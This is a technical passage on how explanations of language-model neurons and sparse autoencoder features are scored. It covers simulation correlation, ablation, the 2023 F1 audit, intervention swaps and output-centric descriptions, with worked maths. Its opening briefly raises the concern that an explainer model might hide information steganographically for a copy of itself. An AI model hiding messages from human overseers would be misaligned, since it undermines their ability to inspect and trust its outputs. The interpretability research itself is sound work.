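A language model that writes explanations for a copy of itself could in principle produce text that helps the copy but means little to a person. Atkinson and Feucht call this concern steganography, the hiding of information in ordinary-looking text. The OpenAI team tested for it by having people compare explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

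Lee and colleagues' study offers some independent support. Five of its authors looked at a display of each neuron's activations and rated explanations of that neuron from five different prompts, without knowing which prompt had produced which explanation. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the order of the prompts is nearly the same by rating as by simulation score.

| Prompt | Simulation score | Human rating (1 to 5) |
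|---|---|---|
| Text plus list of active tokens | 0.293 | 4.31 |
| Active tokens in brackets, plus list | 0.283 | 4.20 |
| Brackets, plus list with activation values | 0.279 | 3.84 |
| Active tokens in brackets | 0.260 | 4.05 |
| OpenAI's original list | 0.242 | 3.49 |

The scores come from neurons on which OpenAI's own explanations had scored above 0.35, and the raters judged a sample of the same kind. Although the ratings and scores agree on the order of the explanations, a rating of 4.31 out of 5 suggests a good explanation, while a correlation of 0.29 suggests a poor one. People looking at a display of activations can approve a description without predicting anything from it. Human preference therefore supports using the score to choose between explanations, but it can't establish how high a score an explanation needs before someone should rely on it.

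The other check used the network itself. Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much its predictions of the next token changed. They compared this with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average, which removes all information about the input:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

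They measured each change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and averaged it over token positions and texts. If the average activation causes a divergence of 0.010 and the simulated activations cause 0.004, the score is 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero. Calibration is essential for this score because the simulated activations are used in the network and must be on the neuron's own scale.

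Atkinson and Feucht describe the ablation check as the gold standard of the two scores, but it takes a lot of compute. The OpenAI team found the correlation to be a reasonable proxy for it and used the correlation for most of their results. The ablation check shows that errors in simulation affect the network's output, but it does not test claims about the neuron's purpose, because the simulated activations pass through the same outgoing connections as the real ones.

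For some tests, the team also handwrote 19 "neuron puzzles", sets of activations that fit a known description. Unlike real neurons, the puzzles have a right answer, so they can test the model that writes explanations without relying on the simulator.

### What OpenAI said the method could not do

OpenAI listed several limits when it published the work. The explanations were short, but a neuron's behaviour may be too complex to describe briefly, because the neuron has many meanings or one that people have no word for. The explanations described what activates a neuron but not its effects. The whole procedure also took a lot of computation.

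The method describes when a neuron is active but doesn't find the mechanism that activates it, so OpenAI concluded that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on text unlike the text it was based on. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same problem in BERT, where a unit's apparent meaning changed from one dataset to another. Scoring on held-out excerpts doesn't protect against this problem when they come from the same dataset as the excerpts used to generate the explanation.

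The team had also noticed that explanations tended to be too broad, before anyone had audited them for precision. According to the paper's list of contributions, Leo Gao was the first to observe this.

Three months later OpenAI reported a small error in the data. It had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of their activation function instead of the original. In GPT-2 small, half of the activations were off by 0.009 or less, and 99.9% by no more than about 0.17. OpenAI said the model behaved very similarly with both versions, so the error is unlikely to have changed the overall findings.

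The published files let others check the scores. They include the simulated activations for each explanation and each neuron's top excerpts, random excerpts from several ranges of its activation, and a completely random sample.

### Anthropic's version for sparse autoencoder features

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic adapted the method to the features of their sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on new examples. The researchers also changed the test set and the scoring formula.

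Each feature's test set consisted of 60 examples of nine tokens, or 540 predictions. About half the examples came from across the range of the feature's activations, weak as well as strong. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations scores lower on such a set, but might not on OpenAI's. Bricken and colleagues considered completely random text the most principled test, but included the activating examples to get a more accurate correlation. In a separate analysis, they reweighted the examples to correct for this choice.

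They used Spearman's correlation instead of Pearson's. It replaces each activation with its rank and then applies the same formula. Tied values share the average of their ranks. In the days-of-the-week example, the real activations 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8 become the ranks 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5, and the simulated activations 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9 become 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is 0.92. Squaring the simulated activations doesn't change their order, so the correlation stays at 0.92. The simulator therefore only has to predict which tokens activate the feature more, not by how much.

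Using ranks also changes how much each error affects the score. If the simulator had predicted 0 on "early" instead of making a small mistake, the Pearson correlation would still round to 0.95, but the rank correlation would rise from 0.92 to 1. For a sparse feature, nearly all the real activations in ordinary text are tied at zero, and any differences a simulator predicts among them count as ranking errors. Scores under the two formulas are therefore not comparable, even on the same examples.

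On this test, Claude predicted the features considerably better than it predicted the neurons of the same small model. This fits the hope that sparse autoencoder features are more likely than neurons to have one meaning. It also fits OpenAI's results in layer 10, where explaining directions instead of neurons improved scores far more than any change of prompt did. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar approach in 2024 for the features of a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. By then, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), simulation had become a popular way to evaluate explanations of language models.

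### The case for correlation

Researchers who use correlation scores argue first that the size of an activation carries information. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* objects to turning activations into zeros and ones because this loses information. A score should reflect the difference between strong and weak activations if that difference matters to the rest of the network, and nothing in the architecture suggests that it doesn't.

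Correlation also needs no binarisation threshold. GPT-2's neurons have no obvious threshold because their activation function is smooth and outputs small non-zero values on most tokens. A threshold at zero counts even the faintest positive activation as a response, and the evaluator has to choose any higher threshold. As the pets example showed, changing the threshold can reverse the ranking of two explanations. This argument is weaker for sparse autoencoder features, whose activations can be exactly zero.

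The method needs no human labels, which made it possible to score every neuron in a model. Choi and colleagues later described all 458,752 neurons in the multilayer-perceptron layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for about $0.046 per neuron. They found prompted simulation too slow even when a single pass gave all of an excerpt's activations, so they trained a smaller model to predict activations directly.

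Scores that are easy to compute can also guide the search for better explanations. For one neuron, Choi and colleagues' explainer proposed five candidates. One, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01, another based on capital letters scored 0.28, and a third that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The top excerpts mix English, Russian and Italian, so a reader would have trouble using them to pick the right candidate, but the scores are far apart. OpenAI's search for directions relied on a related advantage of correlation, which changes smoothly as the weights change, so the program can calculate which adjustment will raise it. The same calculation wouldn't work with a count of yes-or-no matches, because the count changes in jumps.

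Replacing people with a simulator adds the simulator's errors to the score. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger models simulate better, but that even the best in OpenAI's tests fell short of people. Lee and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator because GPT-4's public interface did not provide token probabilities. On neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, new GPT-4 explanations from the original prompt averaged only 0.23. Some decline was expected, since Lee and colleagues had chosen neurons with high scores, and such neurons tend to score lower when measured again. The weaker simulator is the other likely cause. Any score therefore depends on both the explanation and the simulator, and a low score may result from a flaw in either.

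## The 2023 audit that found low F1 scores

In September 2023, four months after OpenAI published its explanations, Huang and colleagues tested some of the best-scoring ones without a simulator. For an observational test, they randomly sampled 300 explanations, about 18% of those that had scored at least 0.8. They checked whether each neuron was active on the inputs its explanation describes and on no others. They also ran an intervention test on a much larger set of explanations, changing activations inside GPT-2 XL and checking whether the model's output changed to match.

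### Two sets of test sentences

On the strict reading, an explanation can fail in two ways. Suppose the explanation is "years between 2000 and 2003". If the neuron doesn't activate on "2001", that is a false positive, or precision error. If it activates on "pizza", that is a false negative, or recall error. Huang and colleagues built a separate set of sentences to look for each type of error.

To find precision errors, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and then write a sentence around each one. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "crucial" and "ignore". To find recall errors, they searched a large body of text for token sequences that activate the neuron, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 which sequences fit the explanation. In one prompt, for "color-related words", GPT-3.5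 picked five of 20 sequences, "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue". The rest included "phoenix", "grandchildren" and "narrow". If all 20 activate the neuron, recall on that list is 5/20, or 0.25.

For a phrase with several tokens, the audit used the highest activation among them (max pooling), so the neuron counted as active if any token's activation was above zero.

They then checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes tokens and has no direct access to their letters. For those explanations they used a pattern-matching program instead. They also removed wrong and ambiguous sentences from the test sets, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to account for much of the result.

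### Precision, recall and F1

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. This means the neurons were inactive on about a third of the inputs that fit their explanations, and about half of the inputs that activated them did not fit. Explanations of form, such as spelling, had higher precision than the rest (0.78 versus 0.62).

Pairing the explanations with randomly chosen neurons gave an F1 of 0.00. GPT-4's explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, though much less than a correlation of 0.8 might suggest.

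Within the sample, the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so a higher original score didn't indicate a higher F1. But every explanation in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow tends to hide any relationship. The two scores may still be related across all 307,200 neurons.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether several neurons together would fit an explanation better than one. For each explanation, they took the N neurons whose explanations were closest to it in meaning and trained a linear probe on their activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds a constant, and counts the group as active if the total is above zero. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on N random neurons from one layer.

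| Neurons | F1, matched neurons | F1, random neurons | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

A probe on a single neuron can learn a better cut-off than zero, but this raised F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60 (first two rows). The threshold at zero is therefore probably not the main reason for the low scores.

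Huang and colleagues suggest that the margin shrinks because the first few matched neurons already include most of the relevant ones, so adding more helps little. That explains why the matched column levels off, but not why the random column climbs by 0.40. A likely reason is that a probe with more activations can combine them to separate the two kinds of sentence, regardless of which neurons it uses. F1 is also easy to raise on a test set like this one. If half the sentences fit the explanation, a probe that always outputs "active" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The 0.73 for 16 matched neurons is therefore weak evidence that the explanation describes them.

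### What the errors look like

One of the 300 explanations was "days of the week". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence that begins "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues found that a neuron with this explanation was consistently active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The explanation's precision errors involved days that did not follow "on". The neuron seems to respond partly to a construction ("on Monday", "on Facebook"), and the explanation mentions only the words that appear in it most often.

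Another explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differ mainly in one adjective. For example, the pandemic had a "negligible" impact on the economy in one sentence and a "drastic" impact in the other. The neuron's activations on the two groups had similar distributions. The neuron apparently responds to descriptions of how big or important something is, and GPT-4's explanation covered only half of that range.

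They also read 100 explanations with recall errors and found at least six where the neuron was active on the opposite of what the explanation describes, such as "above" for an explanation about the word "below". In most cases, though, the extra inputs were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons. Better wording could fix the "small or minor" explanation, but a polysemantic neuron needs a longer explanation that lists its other meanings, or may have no usable short explanation. The F1 score is low in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

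### The case for F1

Oikarinen and colleagues note that the audit does not compare F1 with other metrics or justify choosing it. The audit's design still suggests several arguments for that choice.

People rely on an explanation's recall when they see the neuron active and conclude that the text mentions a day of the week, and on its precision when they use the neuron to catch every mention of a day. F1 is low if either use would often fail, and reporting precision and recall alongside it shows which one.

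The audit also tests each explanation on sentences generated from it, which can expose errors that ordinary text would rarely reveal. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Ten excerpts of ordinary text would seldom contain "2001", but about half of the sentences generated from the explanation would.

The audit also has the strength of combining generated and existing text carefully. Some later methods treat generated inputs as fitting the explanation and a whole dataset of ordinary inputs as not fitting it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of those ordinary inputs do contain the concept, so the labels are incomplete. The audit avoids this problem because GPT-3.5 judged each activating sequence from the corpus separately. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a variant in which human raters measure recall and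 a generator supplies the inputs for measuring precision.

A drawback of the generated sentences is that a rare word counts as much as a common one. Suppose a neuron is active on ten common colour words, which make up 95% of the colour words in ordinary text, and inactive on ten rare ones such as "magenta". The explanation "colour words" has a precision of 0.5 on a list of all 20 words and 0.95 on ordinary text. If recall is 1 in both cases, F1 is 0.67 on the list and 0.97 on ordinary text. The list score is a better guide to whether the explanation means what it appears to mean, while the ordinary-text score is a better guide to how often it will mislead someone reading typical text.

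Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) raise two more objections in *FADE*. Generated test sets often have only 5 to 20 examples, and many of them centre on particular tokens, which works better for a concept like "days of the week" than for an abstract theme. The researchers also prefer to measure precision and recall over every possible threshold, whereas Huang and colleagues used only one.

### Encoded and used information

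Even an F1 of 1 wouldn't show that the rest of the network uses a neuron's activation. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) is Huang and colleagues' source for this distinction between information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses.

That earlier work studied grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense in nine languages and two multilingual models. Researchers at the time usually trained a probe to predict an attribute from a layer's activations, then ranked the neurons by how much they helped. Neurons encode an attribute if a probe can predict it from their activations. Antverg and Belinkov counted a neuron as "used" only if changing its activation changes the model's prediction with respect to that attribute and no other. They also tried a simpler ranking, based on how much a neuron's average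 activation differs between, for instance, singular and plural words. This ranking did not stand out when they tested it with probes, but it was better than the two probe-based rankings at finding neurons that the model used. The neurons that encode an attribute only partly overlapped with those the model uses for it.

They also found that one kind of probe could be more accurate with randomly ranked neurons than another kind was with the neurons it ranked highest. A probe's success therefore depends on the probe as well as on the neurons, which is another reason not to read much into the audit's 16-neuron scores.

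### Swapping activations between prompts

To test whether GPT-2 XL uses a neuron for the concept in its explanation, Huang and colleagues moved activations from one prompt to another. For an explanation about years, the test takes four steps:

1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is".
2. Run the model with Y = 2000 and record the neuron's activation.
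3. Run the model with Y = 2023, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
4. See which year the model predicts. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should be 2001. If the answer is still 2024, then for this task it doesn't.

The score is the share of prompt pairs where the output after the swap matches the expected one. Each task had 256 pairs, built from at least 30 different words or numbers. The swap took place at the tokens that express the concept for neurons in the first half of the network, and at the last token of the prompt for later neurons.

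The researchers chose six concepts that between them cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, or 27%, and wrote two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of explanations | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; say whether one year is before or after another |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb in the past tense; tell verbs with an object from verbs without |
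| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name the city where a landmark stands |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; name the office a person held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Put a verb in the past tense; name the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Make a verb agree; choose the right pronoun |

MLP layers store concepts across many neurons, so the researchers swapped groups of neurons as well as individual ones. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. They compared this ranking with a random one and with one based directly on activations, which ranks neurons higher if they are highly active on the concept's tokens and not on other tokens.

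On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations changed the output about as often as random neurons did. The exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than chance but far worse than the ranking by activations. Huang and colleagues conclude that using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit works about as well as picking neurons at random.

The ranking by activations had an advantage because it used activations from the test prompts themselves. Its success still shows that the tasks were possible and that smaller groups of neurons mattered. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking (1,280 of 6,400) accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Neurons in the middle and later layers changed the output only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together.

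The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Single neurons may still have an effect, because the test counts a success only if the predicted output changes. A neuron that makes 2001 slightly more likely counts the same as one that does nothing, whereas OpenAI's ablation score reflects small changes in the probabilities. Huang and colleagues accept that some untried task might reveal an effect, but argue that each failed task should lower confidence in the explanation.

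### Whether an input description claims a causal role

The intervention test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron helps produce the model's output, but OpenAI had not claimed this about its explanations. A neuron that detects numbers can have an accurate explanation even if it plays no part in converting miles to kilometres.

Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point more formally. An input explanation approximates the function from the network's input x to the unit's activation z. An output explanation approximates the function from z to the network's output, given the activations of all the other units. They consider these different problems of equal importance, and think an ideal account of a neuron would cover both, possibly in two separate texts.

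On this view, the low F1 scores are evidence that the explanations describe the neurons' inputs badly, because F1 tests only how well an explanation matches when the neuron is active. The low intervention scores are not evidence of this, but they still matter to anyone who wants to use the explanations to edit or control a model.

### Scoring effects on the output after 2023

Later researchers mostly stopped expecting one description to pass both tests and started scoring output effects separately. In 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring, which measures how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are. Intervention scoring accounted for some features that scores based on activating inputs had missed.

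Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions by steering, or forcing a unit's activation to a high value while the model generates text. They gave the model open-ended prompts such as "I think" and collected 12 short continuations with the unit amplified. They did the same for two random units, then showed a judge model the description and the three sets of text. The description passed if the judge picked the set produced by amplifying the described unit, so random guessing would pass a third of the time.

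For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, descriptions written from the tokens a feature most directly promotes passed 57% of the time, compared with 49% for descriptions written from top-activating inputs. The input-based descriptions did better on a test of which inputs activate the feature. Giving the explainer model both kinds of evidence generally produced the best results, which supports the view that each contains information the other lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that the 2024 work found a negative correlation between several input scores and its intervention score.

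Puri and colleagues measured how much more often a concept appears in the model's output when they change the unit's activation. They tried a range of strengths, had a judge model rate the continuations, and computed

faithfulness = (highest share of outputs with the concept − share with the unit set to zero) / (1 − share with the unit set to zero)

with negative results counted as 0. If the concept appears in 2% of outputs with the unit at zero and in 19% at the most effective strength, the score is 0.17 / 0.98, or 0.17. That is about the average they found for sparse autoencoder features in one layer of Gemma-2 2B. For neurons in the corresponding layer, the average was 0.01.

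This seems to confirm the doubts about single neurons, but the two interventions were not equally strong. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's existing activation on random text, which is usually small, while for features they started from the highest activation in the whole dataset. Some of the gap may therefore come from this difference in strength. The score also misses units that suppress a concept, because a concept that is already rare can hardly become rarer.

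In September 2026, Liu and colleagues presented an agent that writes separate descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs, tests both, and revises them over up to ten rounds. To score an output description, they amplify the feature and record which tokens become more likely and which less. A judge model then marks the tokens that match the description. The score rises for matching tokens that became more likely and falls for matching tokens that became less likely, with larger changes counting for more. On 100 features, the agent's output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' methods. The agent had an advantage because it could revise its descriptions in response to this score, while the older method writes its description once. A second judge model agreed with 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions on output descriptions.

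One feature is active on text about tourism, and amplifying it promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, which a reader could roughly guess from the input. Another is active on the word "progress", but amplifying it promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", which a reader could not guess even from an accurate description of the input.

### Doubts about single neurons and natural language

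Huang and colleagues concluded from the audit that single neurons are probably the wrong thing to explain, since many neurons are polysemantic and the effects in the audit came from hundreds of neurons at once. They recommend looking at groups of neurons, and at parts of the network outside the layers that OpenAI studied. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 XL alone, and they don't claim that it extends to newer architectures.

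Ordinary language may also be too vague for explaining neurons. OpenAI's explanations include "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". It is unclear whether the first predicts any activation on a question mark, or the second on 1995. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. In conversation, people can ask each other what they mean, but someone reading 300,000 automatically generated explanations can't.

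This vagueness affects F1 more than correlation. Someone who scores "specifically periods" on F1 has to decide whether question marks fit, and either decision may create errors. In correlation scoring, a simulator can predict a high activation for periods and a low one for question marks, which is a natural way to read "specifically". Some of the errors in the audit may therefore come from treating GPT-4's graded description as a yes-or-no rule, although removing ambiguous sentences should have limited this.

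Huang and colleagues considered restricting explanations to a less ambiguous subset of English, but objected that people would then need training to read them, and that a programming language might serve better if so. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a structured language of this general kind. Its evaluation relies on a language model to judge how strongly each text matches a description, so the more precise notation still needs interpretation.

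## Why correlation can be high when F1 is low

The explanations in the 2023 audit had correlation scores of at least 0.8 but a mean F1 of 0.56. The two tests used different formulas, inputs and rules for what counts as a response, and the audit covered only explanations that had already scored well. Each of these factors could produce a gap, and the worked examples below show how large it could be. The examples use invented neurons, not published results, except where a source is named.

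### The formulas on yes-or-no data

If the activations and the concept labels are all zeros and ones, the Pearson correlation can be written with the four counts of the confusion matrix:

r = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

In machine learning this is called the Matthews correlation coefficient. It includes true negatives, which F1 leaves out, so the two might seem likely to diverge when a concept is rare and true negatives make up nearly all the data. In fact they come closer together. Dividing the top and bottom by TN turns the numerator into TP − FP × FN / TN, and the second part of that shrinks towards zero as TN grows. The factors (TN + FP) / TN and (TN + FN) / TN both approach 1. This leaves

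r → TP / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN) ) = √(precision × recall)

Crall (2023) proves this limit in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*. Crall was interested in object detection, where the number of boxes a detector correctly leaves undrawn is practically unlimited. In a revision of the paper, Crall notes that ecologists already knew the result. They wanted a measure of how often two species occur together that adding sites with neither species would not change.

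For a rare concept, then, correlation is the geometric mean of precision and recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The audit's average precision of 0.64 and average recall of 0.50 give a geometric mean of √0.32, or 0.57, and a harmonic mean of 0.56. The table uses 32 true positives, 18 false positives and 32 false negatives, which give the same precision and recall, and varies only the true negatives.

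| True negatives | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 320 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 64,000 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On yes-or-no data, correlation can approach √(precision × recall) but never exceed it, which limits how far correlation and F1 can differ. A correlation of 0.8 requires precision × recall to be at least 0.64. F1 is then at least 0.78, its value when one of them is 1 and the other is 0.64. An explanation therefore cannot have a correlation of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.56 on the same yes-or-no data, whether the concept is rare or common. The gap must come from the strength of the activations, which yes-or-no data leaves out, or from running the two tests on different inputs with different judges.

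### Five top excerpts and five random ones

Suppose a neuron is active on 0.1% of excerpts, and its explanation fits 1% of excerpts, including all those on which the neuron is active. Recall is 1, precision is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. On a large random sample of excerpts, the correlation is 0.31.

Now suppose the test set is five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, with a yes-or-no label for each. The explanation fits all five top excerpts, so it makes a mistake only if a random excerpt is among the 0.9% that fit the explanation without activating the neuron. The chance that none of the five is among them is 0.991⁵, or about 96%, and the correlation is then 1. If exactly one is, the correlation is still 0.82.

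F1 would have been just as misleading here. On the same ten excerpts, it also equals 1 about 96% of the time, and it is 0.91 with one mistake. The choice of excerpts makes this explanation look good with either formula.

Huang and colleagues used their "year 2000 and 2001" example, in which the neuron is active only on "2000", to show that their results were consistent with OpenAI's. If n% of the examples in a corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random examples contains it is

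1 − (1 − n%)⁵ ≈ 5n%

When "2001" occurs in one example in 1,000, the explanation gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. On phrases generated from the explanation, its precision is only about 0.5.

The ten excerpts would rarely reveal the mistake, but how serious it is in ordinary text depends on how common "2001" is. If "2001" is as common as "2000", the explanation's precision in ordinary text is also 0.5, and its correlation on a representative sample would be 0.71. If "2001" is a tenth as common, precision is 0.91 and the correlation is 0.95. In that case the high score is about right for ordinary text, and the generated phrases make the explanation look worse than it is.

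Adding random excerpts reduces the inflation only slowly. For the neuron with an F1 of 0.18, a test needs 332 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including at least one false positive. With 1,000 random excerpts and the same five top ones, the test would contain about nine false positives and six true positives, for a correlation of 0.63. That is still twice the representative value, because top excerpts make up a far larger share of the test than of ordinary text.

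Oversampling top excerpts is harmless if each one counts for less in the final score. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with importance sampling when people score explanations of image neurons. An image-and-text model first guesses which images fit the explanation. Raters then mostly see images likely to be informative, based on this guess and the neuron's activation. Each image is weighted by p/q, where p is its chance of being picked in a uniform random sample and q is its actual chance. In the paper's tests, this estimated the correlation over the whole dataset about as accurately as uniform sampling did with 30 times as many labels. Choosing images by activation alone, with the same correction, was still much better than uniform sampling. For the example neuron, such weights would bring the score back to 0.31,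 but only if the labelled excerpts include some false positives. Five random excerpts usually include none, in which case weighting can't correct the score.

Even with a representative sample, errors by the judge can make a good explanation look bad. The crowd workers in the same study mislabelled about 13% of images. Suppose an explanation fits its neuron perfectly, the neuron is active on 1% of images, and a single worker with that error rate labels each image. False positives would outnumber true positives by about 15 to 1, and the correlation would be 0.21.

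### When every token counts

Getting a high score with a poor explanation was harder under OpenAI's method than these calculations suggest, because OpenAI compared activations on 640 tokens, not on ten whole excerpts. Even if each top excerpt has only one active token, the explanation can still be wrong about the other 635 tokens.

How much difference this makes depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.1% of tokens, and treat the 635 other tokens as if they were inactive tokens from ordinary text. The table compares two explanations that fit every active token. One also fits a further 0.1% of all tokens, and the other a further 0.9%.

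| | Fits another 0.1% | Fits another 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| F1 in ordinary text | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Correlation in ordinary text | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Typical number of false positives in the test | 0 or 1 | 6 |
| Typical correlation in the test | 1.00 or 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Chance of scoring at least 0.8 | 97% | 8% |

The audit included only explanations that scored 0.8 or above. When scored by token, the very broad explanation would usually have scored below 0.8 and been excluded. The moderately broad one would nearly always have been included, and its F1 of 0.67 is not far from what the audit found.

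If a concept appears once in every 100 excerpts, it takes up only one token in 6,400. Five random excerpts will seldom contain it, so the calculation for whole excerpts is about right again. "2001" is probably closer to this case.

The inactive tokens in the top excerpts also differ from ordinary text. A passage that mentions the year 2000 is more likely than most to also mention 2001. Huang and colleagues' formula counts only the five random examples, so it probably overstates how easily such a mistake goes unnoticed.

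The sampling can also hide meanings that the explanation misses. Suppose a neuron responds equally often to two unrelated things and the explanation describes only one of them. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. The five top excerpts may all show the described meaning. If the other meaning appears on one token in 2,000, five random excerpts will not include it about 85% of the time.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the audit's low F1 scores to top-and-random sampling, which their 2025 experiments found often fails to penalise overly broad explanations. The audit's precision of 0.64 fits this account, but broad explanations should have high recall, and the audit's recall was even lower, at 0.50. EleutherAI also describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall, so it is odd that explanations chosen by that score did worse on recall than on precision.

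One likely reason is that the two tests measured recall on different activations. OpenAI's test mainly measured whether an explanation fits the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, while the audit measured whether it fits all inputs that activate the neuron, even weakly.

### Weak activations and the threshold at zero

Suppose an explanation fits ten of 1,000 tokens, and the neuron's activation is 10 on those ten, 0.5 on 30 others, and 0 on the rest. The correlation between the explanation's fit and the activation is 0.996. But if the neuron counts as active above a threshold of zero, it is active on 40 tokens and the explanation fits only ten of them, so recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.40. With a threshold of 1 instead, F1 is 1.

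The table changes the activation of the 30 other tokens and leaves everything else the same.

| Activation of the 30 other tokens | Correlation | F1, threshold at 0 | F1, threshold at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.40 | 1 |

Correlation recovers quickly as the missed activations get weaker, because it depends on their squares. At 0.5, the 30 missed tokens contribute 7.5 to the sum of squared activations, while the ten described tokens contribute 1,000. This is how the two scores can break the limit that holds for yes-or-no data. For a rare concept whose described tokens all have the same activation, the correlation is approximately

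r ≈ 1 / √(1 + m × w²)

where m is the number of missed active tokens per described token and w is their strength relative to the described ones. In the last row m is 3 and w is 0.05.

Whether the correlation of 0.996 or the F1 of 0.40 is the better score depends on what the weak activations do. If they don't affect the rest of the network, the explanation is nearly complete. If many weak activations together have a real effect, the explanation has missed most of what the neuron does. Neither score can distinguish these cases, because both depend only on the neuron's activations, not on their effects.

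Some evidence suggests that real units behave like the one in the example. EleutherAI found that weak activations of sparse autoencoder features tend to fit their explanations less well than strong ones do. Those features are not GPT-2 XL neurons, but the neurons also tend to have several meanings, and an explanation written from top excerpts is not based on any excerpts with weaker activations.

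The audit's threshold at zero could therefore account for much of its low recall, but it cannot account for its low precision. Raising the threshold can only make the neuron count as active on fewer of the inputs that fit the explanation, so precision either stays the same or falls. In the audit, the neurons had no positive activation on about 36% of the inputs that fit their explanations, and these remain errors at any higher threshold. Even if a higher threshold had removed every recall error without costing any precision, the mean F1 could not have risen above 2 × 0.64 / 1.64, or 0.78. (It is a coincidence that this is the same number as the limit for yes-or-no data.)

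The actual gain would probably have been much smaller, since the probe's learned cut-off for a single neuron raised F1 only to 0.60. This result doesn't quite test higher thresholds, because Huang and colleagues trained the probe to separate inputs that fit the explanation from inputs that don't, rather than strong activations from weak ones.

Choosing a better threshold in advance is difficult. Oikarinen and colleagues compared metrics on neurons whose concepts were already known and found that metrics using the full activations did somewhat better than those using activations converted to zeros and ones. They suggest that this conversion loses information and that no single threshold suits every neuron.

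The audit's max pooling also makes longer phrases more likely to count as active. If each token had an independent 30% chance of a slight positive activation, a three-token phrase would count as active 66% of the time. This raises precision for generated phrases, so it may have made the explanations look slightly better than they were.

### The mix of test sentences

The inputs also differed. Common words make up most of the cases in ordinary text, but the audit's generated lists don't reflect how often words occur. The list for "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking" contains "crucial" twice, only because GPT-3.5 repeated itself, and "indispensable" once. As in the earlier example with colour words, counting rare words as much as common ones can reduce precision from 0.95 to 0.5.

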